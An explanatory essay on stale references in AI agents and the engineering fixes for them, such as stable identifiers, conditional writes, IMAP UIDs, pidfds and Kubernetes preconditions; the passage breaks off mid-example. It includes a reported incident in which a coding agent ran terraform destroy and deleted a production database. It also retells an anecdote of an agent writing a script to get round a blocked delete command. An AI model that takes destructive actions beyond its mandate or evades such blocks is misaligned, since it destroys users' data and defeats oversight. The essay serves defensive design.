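# Stale references: when an AI agent acts on something that has changed since it was looked up

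## What a stale reference is and why agents are prone to it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools that list files, read messages, click buttons or send requests to other systems. Software called the runtime executes each call and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model can see when it decides its next step. To change something, the agent has to identify it with a reference, such as a path, a number, a position on a screen or a phrase like "the second one". The reference is stale when it no longer picks out what it did when the agent looked, or when it rests on facts that are no longer true. An agent with a stale reference can delete the wrong file or pay the wrong invoice while following its instructions exactly. Security researchers have described a hostile form of this error since the 1970s, in which an attacker arranges the change,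 but a colleague, a scheduled job or the passage of time can also cause it.

Suppose a user keeps two backups of a database and asks an agent to delete the older one. The agent fetches a list in which item 1 is Monday's backup and item 2 is Tuesday's, and correctly concludes that the user means item 1. While the agent works out its next step, a scheduled clean-up job removes Monday's backup, and Tuesday's becomes item 1.

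If the agent now sends "delete item 1", the system deletes Tuesday's backup, the only one left, and reports success because item 1 existed and the agent had permission to delete it.

Suppose instead that the list gave each backup a stable identifier, a name that never changes and is never reused, such as bk-204 for Monday's backup and bk-205 for Tuesday's. If the agent sent "delete bk-204" after Monday's backup was gone, the system would return an error and the user would lose nothing.

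The agent could also make a conditional write, a change that the system holding the data carries out only if a stated condition is still true at that instant. Here the request would be "delete item 1 if the list is still at version 41". The clean-up job has moved the list to version 42, so the system rejects the request. Even the careless reference by position does no harm, because the system checks the version before it deletes anything.

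Resolving a reference means working out which thing it refers to at a given moment, and the link between the reference and that thing is its binding. In the backup story, the agent resolves "the older one" to item 1, Monday's backup, when it reads the list. The backup system resolves "item 1" to Tuesday's backup when it carries out the deletion. Both resolutions are correct when they are made, but the binding of "item 1" changes between them. That interval is the check-to-use gap, which the security literature calls "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU.

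Looking again just before acting shortens the gap between lookup and action and is usually a good idea, but it does not always recover what the user meant. Suppose the user had asked the agent to delete "the oldest backup". If the agent looked again after the clean-up, it would correctly find that Tuesday's backup is now the oldest and delete it, even though the user meant an earlier one.

### The condition for a shifted target

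Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, put the error into a formula while studying agents that operate web browsers. Call $t_c$ the moment at which the agent captures the observation it will base its action on, and $t_u$ the moment at which the action reaches the live page. The state of the page at those two moments is $s_c$ and $s_u$. The action, exactly as the agent issued it, is $a$. And $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ is "the concrete element or value" that $a$ refers to if one interprets it in state $s$. The agent is exposed when

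$$s_c \neq s_u \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

that is, when the state has changed and the same action now refers to something else.

In the backup story, $a$ is "delete item 1". The state $s_c$ lists Monday's and Tuesday's backups, and $s_u$ lists only Tuesday's. $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c)$ is Monday's backup and $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$ is Tuesday's, so both halves of the condition hold. If the action is instead "delete bk-204", $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$ is empty, so the action cannot delete the wrong backup. Jiang and colleagues saw the same contrast in browsers. A click at screen coordinates hits whatever has moved to that spot, but a click addressed to an element through the page's structure typically fails if the element has disappeared.

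The second half of the formula already implies the first, because $\mathrm{Bind}$ always returns the same answer for the same state. The first half is still useful because it separates a change in the state from a change that makes the reference stale. If the system adds Wednesday's backup at the end of the list, for example, the state changes but "item 1" still means Monday's. Shared data changes often, but most changes don't affect a given reference.

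### Four failures

The formula compares two targets for the same action. It therefore describes a target shift, where the same instruction affects a different thing than intended, but agents also make errors that it describes poorly or not at all.

The target can stay the same while facts about it change. Suppose the clean-up job had removed Tuesday's backup and left Monday's. "Item 1" and bk-204 both still refer to Monday's backup, as the agent intended, but deleting it now destroys the last copy. Jiang and colleagues built a test page of this kind: the user wants a ticket for at most 600 dollars, the page shows 500, and the price refreshes to 700 while the model is planning. The purchase button doesn't change. Their definition of $\mathrm{Bind}$ covers this case because it counts values as well as elements. That is defensible, but it puts two problems that need different fixes under one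 symbol, since a stable identifier keeps a reference from shifting to another target but doesn't help with a changed price.

The target can also be gone or expired. This is often the mildest failure, because the request produces an error and changes nothing. The damage comes from what the agent does next, since it may use the nearest match instead or keep trying. Jiang and colleagues describe a login with a one-time password that expires before the agent submits it. The server sends the agent back to a retry step, and if planning takes longer than the password lasts, the agent can keep retrying indefinitely.

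Finally, an agent can lose its record of which item the user meant even when the world hasn't changed. When a long task outgrows the context, many runtimes replace the older part with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. If the summary includes "the user wants one backup deleted" but not which one, the agent has to guess, or it takes a number from some other list. If it then deletes the wrong backup, it has issued an action $a'$ different from the action $a$ it settled on, but the formula's condition is still false because $s_c = s_u$.

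With the two backups, the three ways of acting fare like this:

| Failure | Between listing and deletion | Delete by position | Delete by identifier | Delete only if the list is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target shift | Job removes Monday's backup | Deletes Tuesday's, the last copy | Returns an error | Refuses |
| Changed facts | Job removes Tuesday's backup | Deletes Monday's, the last copy | Deletes Monday's, the last copy | Refuses |
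| Missing target | Job removes both | Returns an error | Returns an error | Refuses |
| Lost record | Nothing changes; the agent's summary now names Tuesday's | Deletes Tuesday's | Deletes Tuesday's | Deletes Tuesday's |

In the bottom row, the identifier is valid, the list is at the expected version, and every check the backup system could run on its own data would pass. Only the agent's notes and the runtime that stores them can prevent that loss.

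### The file race and the file handle

Programmers first encountered the target shift in files. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, analysed what they treated as its archetype on Unix, the family of operating systems that Linux later imitated. A program running with the rights of the administrator, "root", has to save data to a file for an ordinary user, and should write only where that user is allowed to. It first calls `access` with the file's path to check whether the user may write there, then calls `open` with the same path to open the file for writing. Because the program has root's rights, `open` would succeed on any file, so `access` is the only protection.

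Between the two calls, the user replaces the file at `/tmp/X` with a link to `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of accounts. `open` then opens the account list instead of the file that `access` approved, and the user can write to it. Several versions of the terminal program xterm had this vulnerability in the code that logged a session to a file. Bishop and Dilger called such cases binding flaws, because the programmer wrongly assumes that an identifier stays attached to one object. They traced the wider class to two 1970s research projects on operating system security.

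The trick works because Unix looks up a path afresh on every call, directory by directory, and in principle carries nothing over from the previous lookup. A program can also refer to a file by its file descriptor, a handle that it receives when it opens the file. The handle leads straight to the file, and no other process can redirect it. The program can therefore avoid the flaw by turning the path into a handle once, then making every check and every write through the handle. Bishop and Dilger stated this as a rule about pairs of calls. Two successive calls that both use the path leave room for the flaw. There is no room for it if both calls use the handle, or if the first call opens the file and produces the handle that the second uses. The handle serves as a stable identifier for as long as the program keeps the file open.

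Bishop and Dilger distinguished a change in which object a name refers to from a change in the object itself. A file handle protects only against the first, because another process with the right permissions can still rewrite the contents of a file that the program holds open. They also insisted that a flaw is exploitable only if the program leaves a gap and somebody can alter things during it. When a file is in a directory that only root can touch, nobody else can do that. Agents mostly work with material that other people can change, such as shared inboxes, shared folders, ticket queues and web pages that someone else controls.

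*TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems* (Wei and Pu, 2005) extended the analysis to Linux and listed 224 pairs of file calls that can leave such a gap. The list is long partly because some checks are implicit. A program that deletes a file and then creates a new one under the same name assumes that the name is still free. An agent that makes a folder in one step and fills it in the next relies on the same kind of implicit check. Wei and Pu also counted 20 security advisories of this type issued between 2000 and 2004 by CERT, an organisation that publishes warnings about software flaws. In 11 of those cases, an attacker could gain root access.

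### Version tokens, conditional writes and HTTP

To detect that data has changed since a client read it, a system needs a version token, a number or hash that changes whenever the data does. The client receives the token with the data and sends it back with the write. The system carries out the write only if that token matches the current one.

The web has long had this built in. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard for the protocol that browsers and most online services use, defines a token called the entity tag, or ETag, and a request header called If-Match. The example below applies them to the backup list and shows only the relevant lines of traffic. The GET and PATCH lines begin the client's requests, and the lines with a three-digit code begin the server's replies.

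```
GET /backups

200 OK
ETag: "41"
1 Monday, 2 Tuesday

PATCH /backups
If-Match: "41"
remove item 1

412 Precondition Failed
```

The clean-up job ran between the first reply and the second request, and the list's tag became "42". The server compares "41" with "42", finds no match and returns the 412 code. The standard forbids it to perform the request in that case. The client then fetches the list again, sees that Tuesday's backup is the only one left, and reconsiders. Fielding and colleagues say the header is mainly meant to prevent the "lost update" problem, in which two clients read the same data, both write back a modified copy, and the later write overwrites the earlier one without warning.

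Under the standard, the server evaluates the condition after its ordinary checks on the request and just before it performs the action, so the model's planning time and the network delay both fall outside the gap. There is still a gap inside the server between the comparison and the change, which a well-built server closes by doing both in a single database operation. If a request is repeated and the change appears to have gone through already, the server may return success instead of 412, which helps a client that never received the first confirmation. The standard warns that this is risky when several uncoordinated clients send very similar requests, and recommends returning 412 in that case. Several agents working through one queue would be an example.

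A client cannot assume that a server offers this protection. In a February 2025 discussion on the HTTP working group's mailing list, Glenn Strauss pointed out that clients and servers on the internet vary widely in age and capability, and that a server may not produce an ETag for a resource at all. A server that ignores If-Match will carry out the deletion even if the tag is wrong. Anyone who builds a tool for an agent therefore has to test that each service refuses a request with a wrong tag.

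The idea of checking for changes at the end instead of locking at the start comes from database research. Most databases around 1980 protected shared data with locks, which let a process keep others away from a record until it had finished using it. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) proposed letting each transaction run without locks, in up to three phases. In the read phase, the transaction reads freely but writes only to private copies. In the validation phase, the database compares what the transaction has read with what other transactions have since written. If there is no overlap, the write phase makes the private copies public. Otherwise, the database discards the work and the transaction starts again. The method is called "optimistic" because it is efficient only when conflicts are rare. In the paper's simplest example, two processes each pick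 one of *n* equally popular records at a time, and a lock is necessary only about once in *n* transactions.

Optimistic concurrency control suits agents better than locking, since a lock would keep everyone else out of the record while a model runs or a manager considers an approval. But it handles transactions with very long read phases poorly, and Kung and Robinson treated these as an awkward exception. To validate such a transaction, the database must remember everything that others wrote while it ran. The memory for those records is finite, and once they are gone, validation fails whether or not anything relevant changed. Kung and Robinson also foresaw that a transaction might fail validation repeatedly, and proposed letting it finish with the whole database locked. They could assume that such cases were rare, but agents routinely have long gaps between reading and writing, such as reading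 in the morning and writing in the afternoon.

Whether the condition prevents a mistake depends on what it covers. Kung and Robinson's validation checks everything the transaction read, so it would catch the removal of Tuesday's backup while the agent was preparing to delete Monday's. HTTP's If-Match normally checks only the resource the request addresses. If the agent had sent its deletion to the address of Monday's backup with that backup's tag, the tag would still match after Tuesday's had been removed, and the last copy would be deleted. A predicate check instead tests the facts that matter, such as whether a newer backup exists. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the reverse case, where the version changes but the change may not matter. A data snapshot goes from version 17 to version 18 either because its validation has failed or merely because an audit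 field has changed, and the version token is the same in both cases.

### Why agents widen the gap

In a conventional program, the check and the use may be adjacent lines of code. Wei and Pu put the usual window for an attack on files on the order of milliseconds, which made such attacks hard to carry out and accidents rarer still. In an agent, a language model runs between the check and the use. It reads the context, which may be long, reasons, and sometimes calls further tools before it commits to a step. Jiang and colleagues put the resulting delay at seconds or sometimes more. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average of 1.70 seconds between two dependent tool calls in a simulated workplace chat, hundreds of times longer than the file window. That is long enough for a web page to reload an advertisement or a colleague to move a file, and the agent usually cannot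 prevent such changes. Jiang and colleagues note that browsers offer no standard way for an outside client to freeze a page while the client decides what to do.

The order of an agent's steps is also hard to inspect beforehand. Bishop and Dilger wrote a tool that scanned a program's source code for pairs of calls on the same file path, and on the mail program sendmail it reported 24 places for a human to check. This works because source code fixes the order of the calls. An agent chooses its sequence of calls anew for each request, so whether it checks again before the deletion can vary from run to run. Lilienthal and Hong argue that for this reason the classic defences, which assume a well-defined path of execution, do not carry over to agents.

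Approval steps lengthen the gap much further. A common safeguard pauses the agent before a risky action until a person confirms it. The person sees the request as the agent wrote it, perhaps "Delete item 1 (Monday's backup)?", and may answer a minute later or the next morning. The description in brackets was true when the agent listed the items. Unless the runtime checks again after the confirmation, it will delete whatever is item 1 by then, even if that is no longer Monday's backup. These safeguards also tend to apply to the actions where a stale reference does the most harm.

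Resumed sessions have the same effect without anyone intending a pause. A runtime can save a session's history and restart from it after a crash, or when the user comes back after a weekend. The model then receives the same text as before. Unless the runtime adds the date or a note that time has passed, the model has little sign of the delay, because Friday's listing and the instruction to delete item 1 are as close together in the text as they were on Friday.

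Even within one unbroken session, old tool results stay in the context and look current. When a conventional program reads a value again, it normally overwrites the old one, but an agent's context keeps both. If an agent fetches a list at nine o'clock and again at eleven, both lists are in the context in the same format, each with an item 1, and the model has to work out from their order which is current. More often the agent has only the nine o'clock list, whose text has not changed since it was accurate.

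## Message numbers that shift and process numbers that are reused

Mail programs ran into shifting references long before agents did, because a phone, a laptop and a filter that files newsletters often work on one mailbox at the same time. Many connect through the Internet Message Access Protocol (IMAP), which lets a client read, mark and delete messages on the server. *Internet Message Access Protocol (IMAP)* (Melnikov and Leiba, 2021), the current version of the standard, gives every message two numbers. The sequence number is the message's position in the mailbox, counting from 1. The unique identifier, or UID, stays with one message, and the server doesn't give it to another.

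Message positions are convenient for arithmetic. If the server reports 8 messages and later 11, the client can calculate that three new ones have arrived, numbered 9, 10 and 11. If message 287 in a mailbox of 523 has UID 12345, exactly 286 messages have lower UIDs and 236 have higher ones. This arithmetic works only if the positions have no gaps, so whenever the server permanently removes a message, which IMAP calls expunging, it lowers the number of every later message by one. A message that arrives afterwards can get a number that a different message had before.

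### Deleting messages 3, 4 and 5

Suppose a user looks at a mailbox of eight messages and asks an agent to delete numbers 3, 4 and 5. The agent's mail tool accepts one sequence number per call and removes that message at once. The agent makes three calls:

| Call | Mailbox when the call arrives, by original number | Message removed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3 |
| Delete 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 |
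| Delete 5 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 7 |

All three calls succeed, but message 4 is still there and message 7, which nobody mentioned, is gone. The agent's own first deletion made the rest of its list stale, and no colleague or scheduled job interfered.

If an agent tries to delete the messages at positions $p_1 < p_2 < \dots$ in that order, its $j$-th call removes the message whose original number was $p_j + (j-1)$. An agent trying to delete the first ten messages therefore removes messages 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19. In a mailbox of exactly ten messages, it removes the five odd-numbered ones, and the other five calls fail because only five messages are left. If the agent takes those errors to mean that the messages are already gone, it will report the job as done with half of them still in place.

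The simplest fix is to delete from the highest number down. Removing message 5 renumbers only the messages after it, so 4 and 3 keep their numbers. This needs no special support from the mail system, but it protects the agent only from its own changes. If the user's phone removes message 1 just after the agent has deleted 5, "delete 4" removes the original message 6.

Deleting by UID works in both cases. The agent looks up the UIDs of the three messages, perhaps 207, 211 and 212, and sends those instead. The order of the calls no longer matters, and neither does anything the phone does in between. If the phone has already removed 211, the agent's call to delete it has no effect.

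IMAP deletes messages in two steps. A client sets the `\Deleted` flag on a message, and a later EXPUNGE command removes the flagged messages. Setting a flag doesn't renumber messages, so an agent could flag 3, 4 and 5 in any order and expunge once at the end. The shift in the table comes from a tool that combines both steps in one "delete" call. Plain EXPUNGE is also risky because it removes every flagged message in the mailbox, including any that somebody flagged from another device. *Internet Message Access Protocol (IMAP) - UIDPLUS extension* (Crispin, 2005) added a UID EXPUNGE command, which removes only flagged messages whose UIDs the client lists.

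A conventional mail program can refer to messages by position because the server reports every change. The server sends a notice for each removal, and the program renumbers its table to match. The notices use the shifting numbers, so if the server expunges messages 3, 4 and 5 together, lowest first, it reports the removal of number 3 three times. The server may not send these notices while no command is in progress, which keeps the numbering on both sides in sync. An agent gets little of this protection. A tool that opens a new connection for each call starts with fresh numbers every time and receives no notice of changes between calls. Even if the connection stays open, the notices go to the tool's code and not to the model.

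*IMAP UIDONLY* (Melnikov, 2024) describes an experimental extension that does away with positions altogether. Once a client switches it on, the server rejects any command that contains sequence numbers and announces removals as a list of UIDs. The purpose was to save both sides from maintaining a map between the two numberings, not to prevent wrong deletions. It would still be a good model for agent tools, since a tool that doesn't accept positions can't act on a stale one. An earlier draft kept the number field and always filled it with 0, but the editors considered this too risky because clients that hadn't been updated might have corrupted their stored copies of the mailbox.

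### UIDVALIDITY

A server must give each new message a higher UID than any message already in the mailbox, and a message's UID must not change during a session. The standard is less strict between sessions because some servers can't preserve UIDs. Another program may reorder the stored mail, the storage may have nowhere to keep UIDs, or someone may delete a mailbox and create a new one with the same name.

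For these cases, every mailbox has a second number, UIDVALIDITY, which the server sends when a client opens the mailbox. If the old UIDs are no longer valid, the server must send a higher value than before. Melnikov and Leiba suggest using the date and time at which the server sets the value, or a counter that goes up with every new mailbox.

Suppose that on Friday an agent notes an invoice as UID 212 in the mailbox "Billing", which has UIDVALIDITY 17. Over the weekend an administrator rebuilds the mailbox, and the server renumbers the messages. On Monday UID 212 is a job application. When the agent's tool opens the mailbox, the server reports UIDVALIDITY 18, so the tool should discard every UID it has saved for that mailbox and look for the invoice again.

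The full reference is therefore the mailbox name, the UIDVALIDITY and the UID together. The standard requires that this combination always refer to a single message on that server, and that the message's text, date and size never change. With HTTP's If-Match header, the server refuses an outdated request, but an IMAP server only reports the current UIDVALIDITY. If the client doesn't compare that value with the one it saved, the server will carry out a command on the new message 212. A mail tool that passes only "UID 212" to the model omits the UIDVALIDITY, which would have shown that the mailbox had been rebuilt.

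The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, advises that mail programs that work offline treat everything stored on the client as a cache of the server's state. An agent should treat its notes from Friday the same way, since they may be out of date.

The standard forbids a message's UID to change during a session, but Microsoft's mail server Exchange assigns a new one when another protocol revises the message, according to the company's *Unique Identifiers MUST NOT Change During Session*. An agent that looks up the old UID then finds nothing. This is safer than acting on the wrong message, as long as the agent doesn't conclude that somebody has deleted the one it was looking for.

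### "The third one" and page two

Agents most often encounter positions in the numbered results that their own tools return. Suppose an agent shows a user ten hotel bookings, and the user answers "cancel the third one". By then the agent may have run another search whose results also start at 1, or the tool may sort by date while the user's app sorts by price. The phrase refers to the list as the user saw it. Whenever the runtime shows a list, it can store the booking reference behind each number, translate "the third one" as soon as the user says it, and send only the booking reference to the hotel. If the agent instead repeats the search and cancels whatever comes third, it makes the same mistake as the mail tool that deletes by position.

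Long listings can also cause an error that is harder to notice, because systems return them in pages and often define a page by position. In an IETF extension for mail searches, for example, the client asks for results 1 to 500, then 501 to 1000, in a numbering that deliberately mirrors sequence numbers. Suppose an agent goes through an inbox ten messages at a time and archives four from the first page. The remaining messages move up four places, so when the agent asks for positions 11 to 20, it gets the messages that were originally 15 to 24. It never sees the original 11 to 14, and no call returns an error.

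When a list puts the newest messages first, incoming mail pushes older messages down. If three new messages arrive after the agent reads page one, the last three messages on that page move to page two, so the agent sees them twice and may answer them twice.

Both errors disappear if the agent asks for the next ten messages after a certain UID rather than for positions 11 to 20. An IETF draft applies this idea to whole mailboxes by letting the server divide a mailbox into batches and return their boundaries as UID ranges. If the agent archives four messages from a batch, that batch gets shorter, and no message moves into another batch.

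### Process numbers

A sequence number can change while its message still exists. Other identifiers stay with one thing for as long as it exists and are then reused for another. Linux gives each running program, or process, a number called its process ID (PID), which a user or program normally passes to `kill` to end the process. After the process has finished, Linux can give its PID to a new process.

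Suppose an agent starts a test web server and sees that its PID is 4120. The server crashes, and hours later a database export starts on the same machine and is assigned the same PID. At the end of the task, the agent runs `kill 4120` to shut down its server, which stops the export halfway through. The agent has permission to do this, and `kill` reports no error.

Linux now offers a handle for processes as well as for files, called a PID file descriptor, or pidfd. Linux man-pages' *pidfd_send_signal(2)* describes it as a stable reference to a specific process. According to the page, if that process has ended, a signal sent through the pidfd fails with the error ESRCH ("no such process"), so it can't reach a later process that has reused the number.

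A program can ask Linux to return a pidfd at the moment it starts a new process, which leaves no gap in which the PID could be reused. It can also open a pidfd for an existing PID, but by then the number may already belong to another process, so it needs to open the pidfd before checking what the process is. On the kernel developers' mailing list, Jann Horn of Google gave the example of a version of `killall`, the command that ends every process with a given name, that is immune to reused numbers. It would open a pidfd for each process, read the name through the pidfd, and send the signal through the same pidfd. If it read the name first, the number could pass to another process before it opened the pidfd.

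A language model can't use a pidfd directly, because the model can only write text and the handle exists only inside the program that holds it. The runtime therefore has to hold the handle and give the model a label such as "test server", which the runtime looks up when the model asks to stop that process. If the runtime restarts, it loses the handle, but it can fall back on the PID and the process's start time, which Linux also records. A later process with the same PID will have a later start time, much as a rebuilt mailbox has a higher UIDVALIDITY.

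### Names that pass to a new owner

People reuse names even more often, because they choose names so that they can use them again. Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster, keeps a record called an object for everything it manages. Kubernetes' *Object Names and IDs* explains that only one object of a given kind can have a given name at a time, but after someone deletes that object, a new one can have the same name. Each object also has a UID that is unique across the cluster.

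In some Kubernetes workloads, the system replaces a failed copy of a program with a new copy of the same name. Suppose an agent finds that the copy `db-0` keeps crashing and decides to delete it so that Kubernetes will start a fresh one. While the agent is reading the logs, Kubernetes replaces the copy on its own, and the new `db-0` works. If the agent then deletes `db-0`, it shuts down the working copy.

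A client can prevent this by attaching preconditions to the request. Kubernetes' *Preconditions* lists two fields that an operation such as an update or deletion can carry. With `uid`, the operation goes ahead only if the object is still the same one. With `resourceVersion`, it goes ahead only if the object hasn't changed since the client read it. The version check can be too strict for a running program, because Kubernetes itself updates the object's status from time to time. For the crashing `db-0`, the `uid` check is enough to protect the replacement.

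A reused user name can give the wrong person access. AWS's *Use user IDs in IAM policies for access control and automation*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of John Doe, with the user name `j.doe`. He leaves, the company deletes his account, and then Jane Doe joins and gets the same name. Any policy that grants rights to `j.doe` now gives Jane the rights meant for John. AWS therefore gives every user a unique ID that never changes, and the guide recommends using it in policies.

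In some policies, AWS automatically replaces a user's name with the unique ID. According to AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, this happens when an administrator saves a policy that is attached to a resource, such as a storage bucket, and names a particular user. Renaming a user does no harm, since AWS's *Rename an IAM user* says that the ID stays the same and AWS updates the policies to the new name.

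The drawback is an occasional refusal that looks like a fault. AWS re:Post describes a customer who deleted a user, created it again under the same name, and found that the new user could not open a bucket. The bucket's policy still referred to the deleted user's ID. AWS could not tell whether the new account belonged to the same person, so somebody had to decide and edit the policy. An agent asked to fix such errors should not treat the edit as routine, because putting the name back in the policy gives access to whoever has that name now.

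Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed, makes the principle a rule. Cedar's *Security requirement* demands identifiers that are, among other things, immutable and non-recyclable. These are separate properties, and an identifier can have one without the other:

| Identifier | Can it change while the thing exists? | Can it later refer to something else? |
|---|---|---|
| IMAP sequence number | Yes | Yes |
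| Linux PID | No | Yes |
| Kubernetes name | No | Yes |
| AWS user name | Yes, if someone renames the user | Yes |
| IMAP mailbox name, UIDVALIDITY and UID together | Yes, but UIDVALIDITY must then go up | No |
| Kubernetes UID | No | No |
| AWS user ID | No | No |

### The ABA problem

Checking again whether a process is running doesn't reveal that its number has been reused. If process 4120 exits and a new process gets its number, an agent that checks 4120 before and after the change gets "yes" both times. Programmers call this the ABA problem because a value goes from A to B and back to A, so the first and last readings are the same. The name comes from programs in which several threads share memory. A thread reads a value, prepares an update, and writes it only if the value still matches what it read, but the value can match even if it was changed and then changed back in between.

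Counts have this weakness too. If a mailbox holds 8 messages, somebody deletes one and another arrives, it holds 8 again. IMAP's UIDNEXT, the predicted UID of the next new message, doesn't go back. Melnikov and Leiba require it to change whenever messages arrive, even if someone has expunged them since. A deletion doesn't change UIDNEXT, but it lowers the count. If UIDVALIDITY, UIDNEXT and the count are all the same as before, nothing has arrived or been deleted, so the mailbox contains exactly the same messages.

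A version token that is a hash of the contents is exposed to the ABA problem, because identical contents give an identical hash, while a counter that only goes up avoids it. This matters when the history carries information. Suppose an agent plans to raise a price from 10 to 12 dollars. While it waits for approval, a colleague makes the same change, gets complaints and sets the price back to 10. The hash of the price list still matches the one the agent noted, so the agent raises the price again. With a counter, the write would have failed and somebody might have asked why.

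### A Terraform command that named no target

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev's coding agent, Claude Code, ran a command that deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. The command was from Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up cloud services from a written configuration. Grigorev described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

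Terraform uses a state file to record which real database the word "database" in the configuration refers to. HashiCorp's *State* describes storing these bindings as the file's main purpose. By default, Terraform keeps the file on the local disk as `terraform.tfstate`. The command `terraform destroy` deletes what the state file lists and doesn't have to name any server or database, so the same command can delete different things depending on which state file is in the folder.

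Grigorev wanted to move a new project's website to AWS. To save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, although Claude advised him to keep them apart. He had also just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the whole platform as not yet built and began to create it a second time. He later said in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that the plan listed about a hundred resources when he expected five or six, and that Claude was already applying it because he had let it run without asking permission.

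He stopped it, but some duplicates already existed. He told Claude to find them with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview he added that he had told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile he packed up the Terraform folder on the old computer, copied it across, and pointed Claude to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the state file that listed the duplicates with the one that listed production.

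Then Claude proposed finishing the job with `terraform destroy`, saying this was cleaner than deleting items one at a time. Grigorev saw the proposal and let it go ahead, unaware that the file had changed. The command removed the network, the load balancers, and the database, which held two and a half years of student work, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. It also removed the automated snapshots he had counted on as backups. AWS support found a snapshot he could not see and restored it about 24 hours later.

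Fortune (2026) gave the root cause as a setup mistake on the new laptop that made the automation misidentify what was safe to delete. That explains the duplicates but not the loss, because if Claude had run `terraform destroy` before unpacking the archive, the command would have covered only what Terraform had created that evening. Unpacking the archive changed which file the name `terraform.tfstate` referred to. In the formula from Jiang and colleagues, the action $a$ stayed the same, $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c)$ was the set of duplicates, and $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$ was the production system. The restored file was older but still recorded production correctly, which is why the command destroyed so much of it.

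As with the deleted messages, the agent's own action caused the shift. Grigorev doesn't blame Claude. He said that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into the working folder and then run destroy, because he knew exactly what that would do. In this case, Claude had moved the file, and Grigorev consented based on the earlier situation. Both accounts are his own recollections. They differ slightly on how Claude justified the command but agree on the swap.

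Terraform already had a check for this kind of mix-up, which HashiCorp's *State Storage and Locking* describes. Terraform gives each new state a unique ID, called its lineage, and a serial number that only goes up. The command `terraform state push`, which uploads a state file, refuses to overwrite a state that has a different lineage or a higher serial. The lineages would have differed here, because Terraform had started a new state on the new laptop. But unpacking an archive over a local file bypasses that command, so Terraform didn't compare the lineages.

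A runtime could have made the comparison itself by recording the lineage when the agent listed the duplicates and reading it again before the destroy. Terraform also lets a user save a plan to a file and apply it later. Applying a saved plan is a conditional write, because it fails if the state has changed since the plan was saved. If Claude had saved a destroy plan before unpacking the archive, applying it afterwards would have failed.

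An even simpler check needs no knowledge of Terraform's internals. Claude had already worked out which resources were new. Before deleting anything, the agent or the runtime could have listed what the command would remove and checked whether each item was one of those resources, or whether it was created after the deployment began at ten o'clock that evening. The production database would have failed both tests. Terraform normally prints such a list and waits for a "yes", but Grigorev's timeline describes an auto-approve command, which skips the question. He saw and accepted only the name of the command.

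Several of his later changes address the cause. He moved the state file to shared storage, so unpacking an archive on a laptop no longer changes what Terraform manages, as long as the configuration still points to the shared copy. He gave the new project its own Terraform setup, as Claude had originally suggested. Agents no longer run Terraform commands for him, and he reviews every plan himself.

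He also turned on deletion protection for the database and now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Unlike a check on the reference, these protect the database no matter how a command came to target it. In the interview he was sceptical of blocking individual commands, and retold a story he had seen online about an agent that wrote a script to do the same thing when its delete command was blocked. He thinks giving the agent no access to production at all is stronger protection, though he accepted a weaker arrangement for a project he runs alone.

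### When the identifier is right and the action is wrong

A stable identifier doesn't help when it still refers to the right thing but facts about that thing have changed. The text of an IMAP message with a given UID never changes, but its flags, which record what people have done with it, can change at any time. Suppose an agent drafts a reply to UID 212 in a shared support mailbox, and a colleague answers the message before the agent sends the draft. The message now has the flag `\Answered`, but its UID is still valid, so an agent that checks only the UID will send the customer a second reply, possibly with a different answer. The agent needs to check the flag just before sending, and even then a colleague could reply in the same second.

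Kubernetes has the same limit. If `db-0` recovers without being replaced, its UID doesn't change, and a deletion with the `uid` precondition shuts down a program that has started working again. Adding a `resourceVersion` precondition would probably stop the deletion, but it would also stop many justified ones.

Identifiers also differ in what happens when the model copies one wrongly. IMAP UIDs are often close together, so an agent that writes 211 for 212 may well delete the wrong message. A long random ID with one wrong character almost certainly refers to nothing, so the call fails. A tool that uses short identifiers can lower this risk by also asking for a second detail, such as the sender's name, and refusing the call if the two don't match.

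Sometimes a stable identifier is the wrong choice. If a user asks an agent to restart the web server every night, they mean whichever process is the web server that night. A handle to tonight's process will be useless tomorrow, so the agent should keep the name and look it up each time. But if the user says "cancel the third one," they mean the item that was third when they spoke, and the agent should keep that item even if the order changes. Whether the agent should resolve a phrase once, when the user speaks, or again when it acts depends only on what the user intends.

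## Files that change or move after a coding agent has read them

A coding agent reads a file into its context, works out a change, and then tells an edit tool where to make it. In the meantime, a colleague, a second agent or the agent's own formatting command may have altered the file. Edit tools generally locate the change by a line number, a copy of the text to replace, or a line number with a short hash of that line's content.

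### One edit after a colleague adds two lines

Suppose a settings file gives the number of seconds a web shop waits for each of its services, and a user asks the agent to raise the payment timeout to 45. The agent reads this:

```
1  [email]
2  timeout = 10
3  [payment]
4  timeout = 30
```

Before the agent sends its edit, a colleague adds a section for a new search service at the top:

```
1  [search]
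2  timeout = 30
3  [email]
4  timeout = 10
5  [payment]
6  timeout = 30
```

The result depends on how the agent refers to the line:

| Reference the agent sends | What the tool does |
|---|---|
| Line 4 | Changes the email timeout |
| The text `timeout = 30`, with a tool that takes the first match | Changes the search timeout |
| The text `timeout = 30`, with a tool that requires exactly one match | Refuses, because there are two |
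| The text `[payment]` and `timeout = 30` together | Changes the payment timeout |
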